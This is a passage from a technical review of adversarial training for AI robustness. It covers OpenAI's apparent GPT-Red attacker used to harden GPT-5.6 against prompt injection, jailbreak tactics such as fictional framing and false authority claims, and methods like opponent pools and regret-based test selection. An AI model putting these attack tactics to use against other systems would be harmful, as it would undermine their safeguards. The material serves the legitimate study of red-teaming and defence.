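In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI explained that it finished training the attacker and then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, the production model it wanted to protect. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in the joint training, so this final stage resembles a round of attack and repair, with an attacker that has learned from many earlier opponents. Although GPT-Red was no longer learning, it could still respond to GPT-5.6 if OpenAI let it query new checkpoints, but the published accounts don't specify how often OpenAI refreshed the attacks.

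OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 resists these attacks much better than its predecessors, without losing general ability or refusing more legitimate requests. It also reports that GPT-Red outperformed human attackers on a copy of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, succeeding against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human participants. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, but it did not design the test alone, since Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran the competition, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes.

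Training accounts for only part of the gap between 84% and 13%. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it had to write a single attack without access to the defender. It did much better once it could query the defender repeatedly, and GPT-Red did better still.

### Outside evidence

All these results come from OpenAI itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI used its own evaluation framework and that independent tests are still needed. Outsiders cannot repeat the training or run GPT-Red, so they can only test how well the released models withstand other attacks.

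In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls GPT-Red's results very promising but says human expertise remains critical. The article also reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in attacks hidden in images. OpenAI plans to have human testers cover both.

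The closest thing to an outside check is less favourable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results from a prompt-injection benchmark in which an attacker had up to 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the model, failed in 20.0% of cases, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

These figures appear to come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so they aren't independent either. They also don't compare models with and without this kind of training. OpenAI had trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its paper and its announcement differ), so GPT-5.5 had probably already benefited from the method. Still, if training on the finished GPT-Red's attacks had given GPT-5.6 broad protection against prompt injection, it would probably have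 improved much more over GPT-5.5. Its resistance to GPT-Red may carry over only partly to attackers that work differently.

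## When the adversary cycles, forgets or repeats itself

In joint training, the adversary and the policy can keep beating each other's latest version for thousands of updates without either improving overall. This happens in games as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the policy starts by always playing rock. In each round, the adversary trains until it has the best response to the current policy. The policy then trains until it has the best response to that adversary.

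| Round | Policy | Adversary's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors |
| 4 | Rock | Paper |

The fourth policy is the same as the first, and in every round an opponent who knows the current policy can win every game. Both sides still seem to be learning well, because every update turns a certain loss into a certain win.

The average of the policies does much better. After three rounds, someone who picks one of the three saved versions at random for each game plays each move a third of the time. This is the game's equilibrium, so no opponent can gain against it on average. After ten rounds, four saved versions play rock and three play each of the other moves, so an opponent who always plays paper gains an average of 0.1 points per game. After 100 rounds, the gain falls to 0.01.

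The average works out this well partly because the game is symmetric. Fictitious play is a more reliable method that trains each side against the average of all the opponent's past versions. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves, the averages then approach an equilibrium. If both sides start with rock and switch only when another move is strictly better, they play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and so on. After 976 rounds, an opponent can gain only about 0.03 points per game against the average. But the latest version still plays one predictable move, and both sides will play the next move 78 times in a row.

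Engineers have to keep the earlier versions and choose among them at random to benefit from the average. Averaging the parameters of neural networks would produce a new network, not a mixture of the old ones. Releasing only the latest checkpoint loses the benefit of the average, because the policy is still cycling from one checkpoint to the next.

Small updates don't necessarily prevent cycling. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, the adversary has a single parameter φ, and the failure rate is J = ½ + θφ, with the equilibrium at θ = φ = 0. With a step size of η, the policy subtracts ηφ from θ to lower J, while the adversary adds ηθ to φ to raise it. If both update at once, each update multiplies θ² + φ² by 1 + η², so the parameters spiral away from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, their distance from it doubles about every 140 updates.

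### How to recognise each fault

Cycling means the two sides return to strategies they had abandoned. Forgetting means one side loses an ability it used to have. Mode collapse means the adversary's attacks narrow to a few kinds although others would work. A cycle always involves some forgetting, since the policy must lose its answer to an old attack before that attack can return. But a policy can forget without cycling, like the humanoid runner that got worse against a normal opponent while learning to resist an adversarial one.

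A tester can detect cycling and forgetting by saving checkpoints of both sides and playing every policy against every adversary. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each policy beats the adversary from one round earlier, draws with the one from two rounds earlier and loses to the one from three rounds earlier. A repeating pattern like this suggests cycling. With forgetting, an old attack that had stopped working succeeds again, or a new adversary loses to an old policy that earlier adversaries could beat.

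Wallace and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on one of GPT-Red's prompt-injection tasks. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so the attacker showed little sign of cycling or forgetting on this task.

Such a comparison can't detect mode collapse, because a win rate doesn't measure how similar the winning attacks are. The tester has to collect several attacks on the same goal and measure how much they differ, or count how many use the same tactic. If the attacks become more alike while their success rate stays high or rises, the adversary is collapsing. Each measurement should use attacks from a single checkpoint, because pooling checkpoints can hide the collapse. The rock-paper-scissors adversary, for example, uses all three moves equally over a whole run but only one at any given time.

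### Swings in a simulated network

In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) trained an attacker and a defender on a small simulated computer network. Two servers stand between the attacker's computer and its target. In each round, the attacker either scans a server for weaknesses or strengthens one of four types of attack on it. The defender either strengthens a server's protection against one type or improves its ability to detect attacks. The attacker wins by breaking into the target, and the defender wins by detecting the attacker first.

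Against a fixed defender, the attacker's policy settled after about 500 training iterations and always chose the same action in a given situation. When both sides learned, play settled after about 1,000 of the 10,000 iterations in two networks with strong initial defences. In a third network, where all the defences were weak, the attacker's win rate swung up and down by growing amounts. The published curves average five training runs, and swings that are out of step partly cancel, so the swings in single runs may have been larger.

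The policies that did settle against a learning opponent chose at random among several actions. This fits the rock-paper-scissors example, where only a random mixture is safe from an opponent that adapts.

The swings in the third network occurred even though Hammar and Stadler used a common remedy, an opponent pool. The training program saved both policies every 50 iterations and later drew some opponents from the saved versions. All their runs used the pool, so the study doesn't show whether the other two networks would have been stable without it.

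### Three training schedules for wind turbines

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, found forgetting in both the controller and the adversary. They simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine leaves slow, disturbed air behind it, which reduces the rear turbine's power. A learned controller can turn the turbines slightly out of the wind to steer this air aside. The adversary tries to reduce total power by falsifying sensor readings, within limits such as 10 degrees for wind direction.

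The study compared three training schedules. In the arms race, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary, as in the rock-paper-scissors table. In "synthetic self-play", each new controller trained against a pool of all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise, with one picked at random for each episode. In ordinary self-play, the controller and adversary learned at the same time.

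The arms-race controller from iteration 6 could no longer handle ordinary sensor noise, and the one from iteration 9 did badly even with accurate readings. The adversaries also forgot. Later ones from the arms race and the pool schedule did less damage than the first one did to a conventional controller, which calculates the turbine angles from a model of the airflow.

The pool schedule produced the best controllers for accurate readings and ordinary noise in almost every iteration. But after iteration 8, its controller also lost the ability to work with accurate readings. This may be because the pool, as described, contained noise and past adversaries but no episodes with accurate readings.

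Self-play appeared to settle with the adversary dominating, but the other two schedules did not settle. Quick and colleagues think it likely that none of the three would ever converge.

The arms race still produced the most robust controller. Against the worst adversary in the final comparison, it generated 7.9% more power than turbines that faced the wind, while a controller trained only on random noise generated 39% less. But Quick and colleagues picked the arms-race controller from iteration 7, before training ended, because it did better on average against the arms-race adversaries than those from other iterations. Its success is therefore also evidence for saving checkpoints and testing them against many adversaries. They warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, so the ranking of the three schedules is uncertain.

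### One defender or many

In preliminary runs with only one defender, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, so GPT-Red trained against several. Some of these defenders were especially robust to particular kinds of attack. If one defender resists forged authority and another resists imitations of its own reasoning, no single attack beats both, so the attacker has to learn what works against each.

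Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders. When they replayed the attacks that had succeeded against one defender on the other eight, the attacks often failed. The attacker had evidently learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

This is weaker evidence about variety than it may seem, because an attacker could use a different attack for each of the nine defenders and still repeat itself against any one of them. The paper also gives no figures for the single-defender runs, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The experiment does suggest that having several opponents can produce different attacks even when those opponents are frozen, as the nine defenders were.

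### Does joint training narrow the attacks?

The Self-RedTeam study found more varied attacks when attacker and defender trained together, while two later studies report that attacks become less varied in this kind of training. These findings come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, introduced AdvGRPO, which trains a separate attacker and defender with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each harmful goal, the attacker writes a group of eight attacks. A judge scores the results, and the training program calculates each attack's advantage:

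advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of the eight attacks use a fictional story and succeed, while the other two use a false claim of authority and fail this time. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each attack that uses a story has an advantage of 0.58, and each that claims authority has an advantage of −1.73. Claiming authority then becomes rarer, even if it works half the time on average. If all eight attacks had succeeded, every advantage would have been zero, and nothing would have made the rarer tactic more common.

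In AdvGRPO's joint training, the attacker and defender alternate, each learning for ten steps while the other is frozen. The attacker goes first and has already had some training of its own. Joint training with the larger of two attackers cut the share of disguised requests from WildJailbreak that a 7-billion-parameter defender answered harmfully from 85.9% to 21.2%. On a collection of widely shared jailbreak prompts, the share fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain the weaker protection there.

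However, their diversity figures come from attackers that trained alone for 200 steps against a frozen model, GPT-4.1, rather than from joint training. The comparison also has no untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed. The evidence of narrowing is that the attacker's word choice became more predictable and almost all the sampled attacks used the same kind of fictional story. This agrees with Self-RedTeam's finding that an attacker repeats itself when its defender never changes.

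*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* measured diversity during joint training. The 14-billion-parameter attacker was trained with GRPO and rewarded only for successful attacks. The defender was trained with direct preference optimization to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it had given. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. A separate model converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the study measured diversity as the average distance between these lists for attacks with the same goal.

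After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's spread. The first attack succeeded against the original defender on between 58% and 85% of goals, up from at most 4%. In two runs, the spread first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value and did not fall permanently below three-quarters of that value until near the end.

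Part of the measured loss may come from length, because the attacks grew longer in all three runs and longer texts tend to lie closer together by this measure even before training. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the retained spread to between 68% and 72%. The decision to stop also came after the spread had fallen below the study's threshold in every run, which could make the loss look somewhat more certain than it is.

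| | Self-RedTeam | Bullwinkel and colleagues (diversity test) | *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Same model as the attacker, learning | Separate model, frozen | Separate model, learning |
| Attacker's update rule | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | GRPO |
| Schedule | Both roles together | Attacker only | Two attacker updates, then one defender update |
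| Main measures | Shares of tactics, similarity of meaning | Shared phrases, similarity of meaning | Similarity of meaning among attacks on one goal |
| Compared with | Attacker trained against a fixed defender | Attackers trained to keep their wording varied | Untrained attacker |

These findings can all be true. Suppose an untrained attacker's attacks have a spread of 1, joint training reduces it to 0.6, and training against a fixed defender reduces it to 0.4. Joint training then produces less varied attacks than the untrained attacker does, but more varied ones than training against a fixed defender. The study that compared a jointly trained attacker with an untrained one did not also train one against a fixed defender, so it can't show whether joint training slowed the narrowing or contributed to it.

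The choice of measure also affects how much narrowing is detected. In one of the three runs, fictional and hypothetical framing made up 79% of the successful attacks by the end. In another, four tactics each made up between 17% and 32%. Both runs lost almost the same amount of spread, so an attacker can keep using several tactics overall while its attacks on any one goal become more alike. Self-RedTeam's main measure, the share of each tactic, would have missed most of the narrowing in the run with four common tactics.

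Differences in the update rule may also contribute. GRPO compares attacks on the same goal with each other, so a slightly less successful tactic loses directly to a better one. None of these experiments changed only the update rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the schedule by switching sides after every step instead of every ten. The resulting defenders were slightly less safe on average, but the difference was within the variation between runs, and the test did not measure diversity.

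### Pools of past opponents

Training against a pool of opponents counters forgetting because old attacks keep appearing. It can also reduce cycling because the policy has to respond to a mixture of opponents, as in fictitious play. KataGo's lasting resistance to adversaries from earlier rounds of repair offers some support. The wind-turbine and network studies suggest that the benefit is real but limited, since one pool-trained controller still forgot a skill and one network still produced growing swings.

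The pool takes little storage but slows learning. If the training program picks uniformly from 50 saved adversaries, the newest one appears in 2% of episodes. A policy that needs 1,000 episodes against that adversary to learn a defence therefore needs 50,000 episodes in total. Picking recent adversaries more often speeds up learning but weakens the protection against forgetting.

A pool also can't supply kinds of attack that no adversary has found. All nine of the Go adversaries captured a ring, so a pool of them contained many variations of one kind of attack.

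### Policy-space response oracles

Instead of treating all saved opponents equally, policy-space response oracles calculate how often to use each one:

1. Play every saved policy against every saved adversary and record the average results in a table.
2. Calculate the equilibrium of the game in which each side can only choose among its saved versions.
3. Train a new policy against the equilibrium mixture of adversaries, and a new adversary against the mixture of policies.
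4. Add both to the saved versions and repeat until neither new version gains anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both sides again start with rock. The best response is paper, so each side adds it. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so each side adds scissors. The next equilibrium uses each move a third of the time, and no new response can beat it. The method finds the exact equilibrium after two additions, while fictitious play is still slightly off after 976 rounds.

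This directly addresses cycling, and it reduces forgetting as long as the engineers deploy the whole mixture. The rock-paper-scissors result demonstrates the principle but isn't evidence about large neural networks, and neither the wind-turbine study nor the network study tried the method. Each response is limited by the training that produced it, and in Go, training a single new adversary could take over 1,000 GPU-days. Filling the table also takes 250,000 games if there are 50 versions on each side and each of the 2,500 entries gets 100 games. If a policy fails against some adversary once in 10,000 games, the 100 games between them will almost certainly show no failure.

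### Keeping several policies

Populations can also consist of defenders that remain in use after training, so that no single network has to retain every defence. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, trained sets of five controllers for simulated robots whose sensor readings an attacker could alter. The training program added one controller at a time, searching for a controller and an attack against which it did much better than any existing controller. During operation, the program picked a controller at random for each episode, favouring those that had earned high rewards.

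Against the strongest attack, the set of controllers earned an average reward of 5,803 on a two-legged walking robot, compared with 2,722 for the best single controller trained by earlier methods. On a four-legged robot, the rewards were 4,312 and 3,164. The gains on two other robots were small compared with the variation between episodes. Even sets of three or fewer controllers did better than the earlier methods.

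Training took about twice as long as for those methods. The program also needed up to 800 episodes to identify the best controller for an unfamiliar attack, and a real robot could fail many times in that period. Liu and colleagues prove that some problems need far larger sets. In one task with only two states, two actions and episodes of H steps, any set of fewer than 2^H policies falls at least a quarter of a point short of the best policy against some attacker. For 20 steps, that is over a million policies.

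Training an attacker against a population of defenders, as in GPT-Red, serves mainly to prevent mode collapse in the attacker. It helps only if the defenders have different weaknesses. Using nine copies of the same model would multiply the compute needed for training without pushing the attacker to vary its attacks.

### Diversity rewards and resets

Another way to counter mode collapse is to reward the attacker for variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried adding a bonus for less predictable wording. The average distance between attacks on the same goal rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent. A different method kept the wording from becoming more predictable without reducing success, but the distance stayed at 0.30. With both methods, the attacks still used a small set of fictional or professional settings.

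They conclude that the reward has to apply to the strategy instead of the individual words, and propose an extra reward for strategies that differ from earlier attacks. They did not test this. Such a reward would require a reliable way to tell when two strategies differ, because the attacker will exploit any weakness in the measure. For example, if the reward depended on distance in meaning, the attacker might get more reward by writing shorter attacks, since shorter texts tended to be further apart even before training.

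Resetting the attacker after each repair, as Active Attacks does, should stop it from repeating one tactic, although the paper's results don't isolate this effect. A reset doesn't prevent forgetting, so the training program still needs to keep the old attacks.

Resetting the attacker can leave it too weak. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started joint training with an untrained attacker, the defender soon dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The resulting defenders answered 32.1% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests harmfully on average, compared with 21.8% when the attacker had trained beforehand. This difference could be due to chance, since there were three runs of each kind and those with the untrained attacker had a standard deviation of 16.9 percentage points. Still, it is a reason to train a reset attacker against a frozen defender for a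 while before both resume learning.

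## Keeping hard tests realistic and solvable

Pools, resets and diversity rewards make an adversary's tests more varied, but the tests can still be impossible to pass or unlike anything that occurs in use. An adversary rewarded only for making the policy fail tends to produce more of these impossible or unrealistic tests as the policy improves.

### A car one metre from a wall

Suppose an adversary chooses how far from a wall a car starts, always at a full speed of 30 metres per second. If the brakes slow it by 8 metres per second each second, the car needs 56 metres to stop. If it starts one metre away, it hits the wall at 29.7 metres per second whatever the policy does.

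Early in training, the policy might crash in 95% of episodes that start 70 metres away and in all episodes that start one metre away, so the adversary gains little by choosing the shorter distance. Once training has cut the crash rate at 70 metres to 10%, choosing the shorter distance gives the adversary ten times the reward.

Training on an impossible start teaches the policy nothing, because every action ends in the same crash. It also makes the minimax objective useless, because every policy then has a worst-case failure probability of 100%. So, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* that the same happens if an adversary can combine an extreme snowstorm with a high starting speed.

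*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports this drift in two experiments. In one, an adversary that built mazes learned to put the goal out of reach. In the other, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the researchers raised the limit on those forces over 300 training iterations. At the full limit, the adversary could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

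A test can also be passable but unrealistic, like a wall that suddenly appears across a motorway. Some realistic tests are impossible to pass, such as when a pedestrian steps out one metre in front of a fast car. Engineers can leave that case out of training, but a tester who estimates the overall risk has to count it.

### Penalising improbable tests

One correction is to make improbable tests less rewarding for the adversary. It could maximise

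log f(x,θ) + w · log D(x),

where w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 0, only the failure probability matters. With w = 1, the adversary ranks inputs by D(x)·f(x,θ), their contribution to the overall risk. Adaptive stress testing uses a similar term.

This penalty discourages the start one metre from the wall if such starts hardly ever occur, but it can also hide severe failures. Suppose a policy scrapes a bollard on one trip in 1,000 and causes a motorway collision on one in a million, and the collision does 100,000 times as much harm. With w = 1, the scrape scores higher because it is 1,000 times as likely, although the collisions do 100 times as much harm in total. Adding the logarithm of the harm to the score would reverse the order, but requires an estimate of the harm. The penalty also relies on estimates of D(x), which are least certain for rare inputs. For attacks on language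 models, there is often no agreed natural distribution to estimate.

Policies can do badly on rare inputs that they could have learned to handle. So and colleagues studied a driving task in which the car, in extremely rare cases, had to overtake through a tight gap to stay safe. A policy whose training method seldom sampled these cases crashed, but one that encountered them far more often during training got through.

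### Checking that a test is allowed

A validity check rejects tests that break stated rules, however likely they are to cause a failure. Wallace and colleagues used such checks to keep GPT-Red from altering things a real attacker could not reach. For example, GPT-Red is allowed to edit the body of an e-mail, a marked region of a web page or a downloaded market report. It is not allowed to change how the search tool works or edit privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions.

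An attack's content may also have to match the format that a tool normally returns or stay within a length limit. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new image must preserve the facts, labels and values that the defender needs for its task, so that a defender that ignores the attack can still finish the task.

For attacks that seek harmful answers, the checks reject conversations that no plausible user would have. They also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Programs do some of the checking and language models do the rest, and an invalid attack receives no reward.

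Wallace and colleagues judged their checks highly effective, but their assessment was qualitative and gave no error rate. The acceptable error rate falls as the defender improves. Suppose the checks wrongly accept 1% of invalid attacks, and the accepted ones always succeed. An attacker that submits only invalid attacks is then rewarded 1% of the time. That is worse than submitting valid attacks when 20% of those succeed, but better when only 0.5% do.

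Rules also need the right thresholds. A rule that the car must start at least 56 metres from the wall would allow a start at 57 metres, where the policy has less than 0.03 seconds to begin braking.

### Rewarding tests that another policy can pass

A regret objective avoids having to state in advance which tests are solvable. If U is the expected reward on a test, then

regret(x,θ) = U(best policy, x) − U(current policy, x).

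If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, regret is the current policy's failure probability minus the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve. The table shows regret for three starting distances. Even the best policy sometimes crashes from 70 metres because the road can be slippery.

| Distance to the wall | Crash rate, current policy | Crash rate, best policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
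| 1 metre | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 70 metres | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 200 metres | 3% | 0% | 0.03 |

An adversary that maximises failure chooses one metre, while one that maximises regret chooses 70 metres. If training then cuts the crash rate at 70 metres to 12%, the regret there drops to 0.02 and the regret-maximising adversary moves on to 200 metres, but the failure-maximising adversary still chooses one metre.

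The best policy is unknown, so Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: an adversary that builds the test, the policy that engineers want to improve, and an antagonist that attempts the same tests. After both learners have made several attempts, the program estimates

regret ≈ antagonist's best reward − policy's average reward.

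The adversary designs tests to widen the gap between the antagonist's score and the policy's. The antagonist also learns to widen this gap, while the policy learns to narrow it. If a test is impossible, the antagonist and the policy both fail, so the adversary gets no reward. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary does best with the easiest test that the antagonist passes and the policy fails, so the tests should get harder gradually.

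Dennis and colleagues prove that the policy has the smallest achievable worst-case regret at an equilibrium where the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible. If some policy can pass every solvable test, and a pass always earns clearly more than a failure, the equilibrium policy must also pass them all. For example, with rewards of 0 and 1, passing every solvable test gives zero regret everywhere, so a policy that always fails one, with a regret of 1 there, cannot have the smallest worst-case regret. As with Self-RedTeam's theorem, nothing guarantees that training reaches the equilibrium.

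PAIRED did better than the alternatives on unfamiliar mazes designed by a person. Its policies solved two of the hardest mazes in 40% and 18% of trials. Policies trained against a failure-maximising adversary solved the same two in 10% and 0% of trials, and policies trained on random mazes scored 0% on both.

However, the antagonist is only a stand-in for the best policy. If neither learner can pass a solvable test, PAIRED assigns that test no regret. The adversary is also hard to train because it must specify a whole environment before it receives any reward, as *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes.

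### Replaying and editing tests

Selecting among random tests is easier than learning to build them. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a method that saves the tests a policy has met, scores each one, and replays those with high scores. The score uses the policy's value network, which predicts the reward still to come. Let V(s_t) be the prediction in state s_t, and let r_t be the reward at step t. The prediction error is

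δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where γ is the discount factor. A weighted sum of the errors from step t onwards, A_t = Σ (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k over k ≥ t, measures how much better or worse the episode went than predicted. The setting λ controls how much later errors count. The score is the average size of A_t, regardless of sign.

Scoring tests by the value network's errors tends to exclude impossible tests without identifying them as impossible. The network soon learns that a car one metre from the wall will crash, so its errors shrink and the test's score falls. The same happens with a solvable test that is still far too hard for the policy.

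Old scores describe an earlier policy, so the replay probability also depends on how long ago the policy last met the test:

P(test i) = (1−ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_age(i).

P_score is based on the test's rank, and P_age is proportional to the number of episodes since the test was last used. Suppose three tests have P_score values of 55%, 27% and 18%, and were last used 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago. With ρ = 0.1, the third test's replay probability rises from 18% to 23%, so the program is more likely to update its score. Replay significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 video games.

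The 2020 method lacked PAIRED's guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) supplied one by scoring tests with estimates of regret and letting the policy learn only from replayed tests. The program still runs new random tests, but only to score them. For rewards between 0 and 1, if a share q of the learning comes from tests that maximise true regret and the rest from random tests, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(1−q) of the minimum. This guarantees nothing at q = 0.5 and the minimum worst-case regret at q = 1.

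Jiang and colleagues also found that PAIRED often generated simple racing tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Their replay method instead selected the most challenging of the random tracks.

ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small random edits to high-scoring tests and scores the results. In the car example, it could start with a wall 200 metres away and move it closer in steps. Tests with the wall about 70 metres away would score well, while those with it about one metre away should score close to zero.

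### What the substitutes for regret measure

Replay and ACCEL need no antagonist, but they still need an estimate of regret. Two are common:

- positive value loss, the average over the episode of max(A_t, 0);
- maximum Monte Carlo, the average of R_max − V(s_t), where R_max is the highest reward the policy has ever earned on the test.

Positive value loss measures how often and by how much an episode goes better than the value network predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the best past result with the value network's current prediction. Both give low scores to solvable tests that the policy has never passed.

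If the network cannot distinguish easy tests from hard ones and predicts a reward of 0.6 for all of them, Maximum Monte Carlo gives a score of 0.4 to every test the policy has ever passed, whether the policy passes it 10% of the time or always. Tests the policy has never passed get −0.6. The score therefore rises with the success rate, while the true regret on a solvable test falls.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a similar problem in a simulated robot that navigates with laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 tests, spread evenly across ten bands of success rate, and compared the scores with success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss gave some priority to tests the policy passed only sometimes, but was so noisy that tests the policy had already mastered also ranked high. Rutherford and colleagues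 suspect the cause is poor value predictions, since the robot sees little of its surroundings. This analysis used one trained policy, so the correlations may be stronger or weaker elsewhere.

They also trained policies using nearly exact regret. If a perfect policy would always pass a test, regret is 1−p, where p is the current policy's success rate. This score worked well when they trained only on solvable tests, but badly without that restriction, because impossible tests received the highest scores. The problem was therefore the estimates of regret, not the objective.

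### Tests that the policy passes half the time

Rutherford and colleagues instead score each test by

p(1−p).

The first factor, p, is the chance that an attempt produces a success the policy can learn from, and the second, 1 − p, is the room for improvement. Their product is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for tests that the policy always passes or always fails. In the car example, the product is 0 at one metre, 0.24 at 70 metres and 0.03 at 200 metres, which ranks the three distances in the same order as regret does.

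This score is closely related to PAIRED's estimate. Suppose the antagonist is exactly as good as the policy and makes two attempts. At least one attempt passes with probability 1−(1−p)², and subtracting the policy's average pass rate, p, leaves p(1−p). PAIRED would therefore assign regret to such a test even though the two learners are equally good.

By default, Rutherford and colleagues' program runs the policy on 5,000 random tests and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. It draws half of the training tests from these and half at random, then selects again after 50 updates. With a single robot, all the methods did about equally well on average over random solvable tests, but Rutherford and colleagues' method did best on each policy's worst tests. The method requires many extra episodes and suits tasks with a clear pass or fail.

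The score p(1−p) is much less suitable for finding rare failures. A test that the policy fails once in 1,000 attempts scores about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a test it fails half the time. With ten attempts, there is a 99% chance of seeing no failures and estimating the score as zero. Replacing the score with regret would not help, because the exact regret would also be 0.001.

Regret and p(1−p) differ on tests that the policy usually fails. If it fails a solvable test 99% of the time, the regret is 0.99, but p(1−p) is about 0.01, the same as for a test it fails 1% of the time. Rare inputs are a further problem because the program has to draw them before it can score them, and 5,000 random tests may well include none. Testing a reliable policy therefore requires a way to find rare failures, such as a failure predictor or multilevel splitting, before any of these scores can be useful.

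### Unsolved or unsolvable?

Since 2025, researchers have tried both to improve regret estimates and to replace them. *TRACED* (2025) adds next-state prediction error to positive value loss. Its theorem gives a tighter bound on the estimation error if the added term is suitably weighted, but the estimate itself may not be more accurate. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* combines regret with the novelty of a test.

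Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, estimate a test's regret by looking for moments when the policy was in a better position than at the start. Suppose the policy passes a test 30% of the time, but one attempt leads to a state from which it would pass 80% of the time. In a deterministic environment, a policy that repeated those moves would pass at least 80% of the time, so the regret is at least 0.5. In practice the value network estimates these chances and may overestimate them on an impossible test. Mead and colleagues therefore set the regret estimate to zero for any test the policy has never passed.

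Mead and colleagues tested the score on mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route and the policy has to fetch a key. Replay worked much better with this score than with either of the older regret estimates, and p(1−p) also did poorly. They suggest that the final result alone carries too little information when a few unusual tests require a more complex skill.

Scoring every unpassed test as zero still treats tests that are not yet solved as unsolvable. In a deterministic simulation, one pass proves that a test is solvable, but a failure may only mean that the policy is not good enough. To avoid this mistake, So and colleagues train a classifier to recognise tests that resemble those already passed. They then mix three kinds of test: ordinary ones, those the classifier does not yet label solvable, and those that an earlier version of the policy passed but the current one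 handles badly.

In the simulated hopping robot, the second kind eventually concentrated a third of the training on a gap between two platforms, which the policy learned to cope with. Across the tasks tested, the method covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best earlier method. However, impossible tests never leave the second group, so the car one metre from the wall would keep using up training episodes. The method also needs a deterministic simulation, because a single pass in a random one could be luck.

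None of these scores has become standard. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted p(1−p), citing the poor performance of the older regret estimates. *PACE* (2026) instead measures how much training on a test changes the policy's parameters. This avoids errors in the value network, but a large parameter change does not necessarily make the policy safer.

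## Measuring progress when the tests keep changing

A score such as regret helps a training program choose its next tests, but engineers also need to know whether the policy is getting safer. They can't judge this from the adversary's success rate when the adversary is changing too, because a drop from 30% to 10% could mean that the policy has become stronger or that the adversary has become weaker.

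### Comparing checkpoints

Testing every saved policy checkpoint against every saved adversary, which reveals cycling and forgetting, can also distinguish between these explanations. The table gives hypothetical attack success rates (the share of attempts that succeed).

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Policy 2 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Policy 3 | 5% | 15% | 30% |

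During training, engineers see only the diagonal, where each policy meets the adversary from the same stage. The failure rate there stays at 30% even though both sides improve. The rate falls down each column, where the adversary is fixed and the policy improves, and rises along each row, where the policy is fixed and the adversary improves.

The diagonal can also suggest progress when the policy has not improved. If all three policies failed 30% of the time against the first adversary, 20% against the second and 10% against the third, the failure rate along the diagonal would fall by two-thirds.

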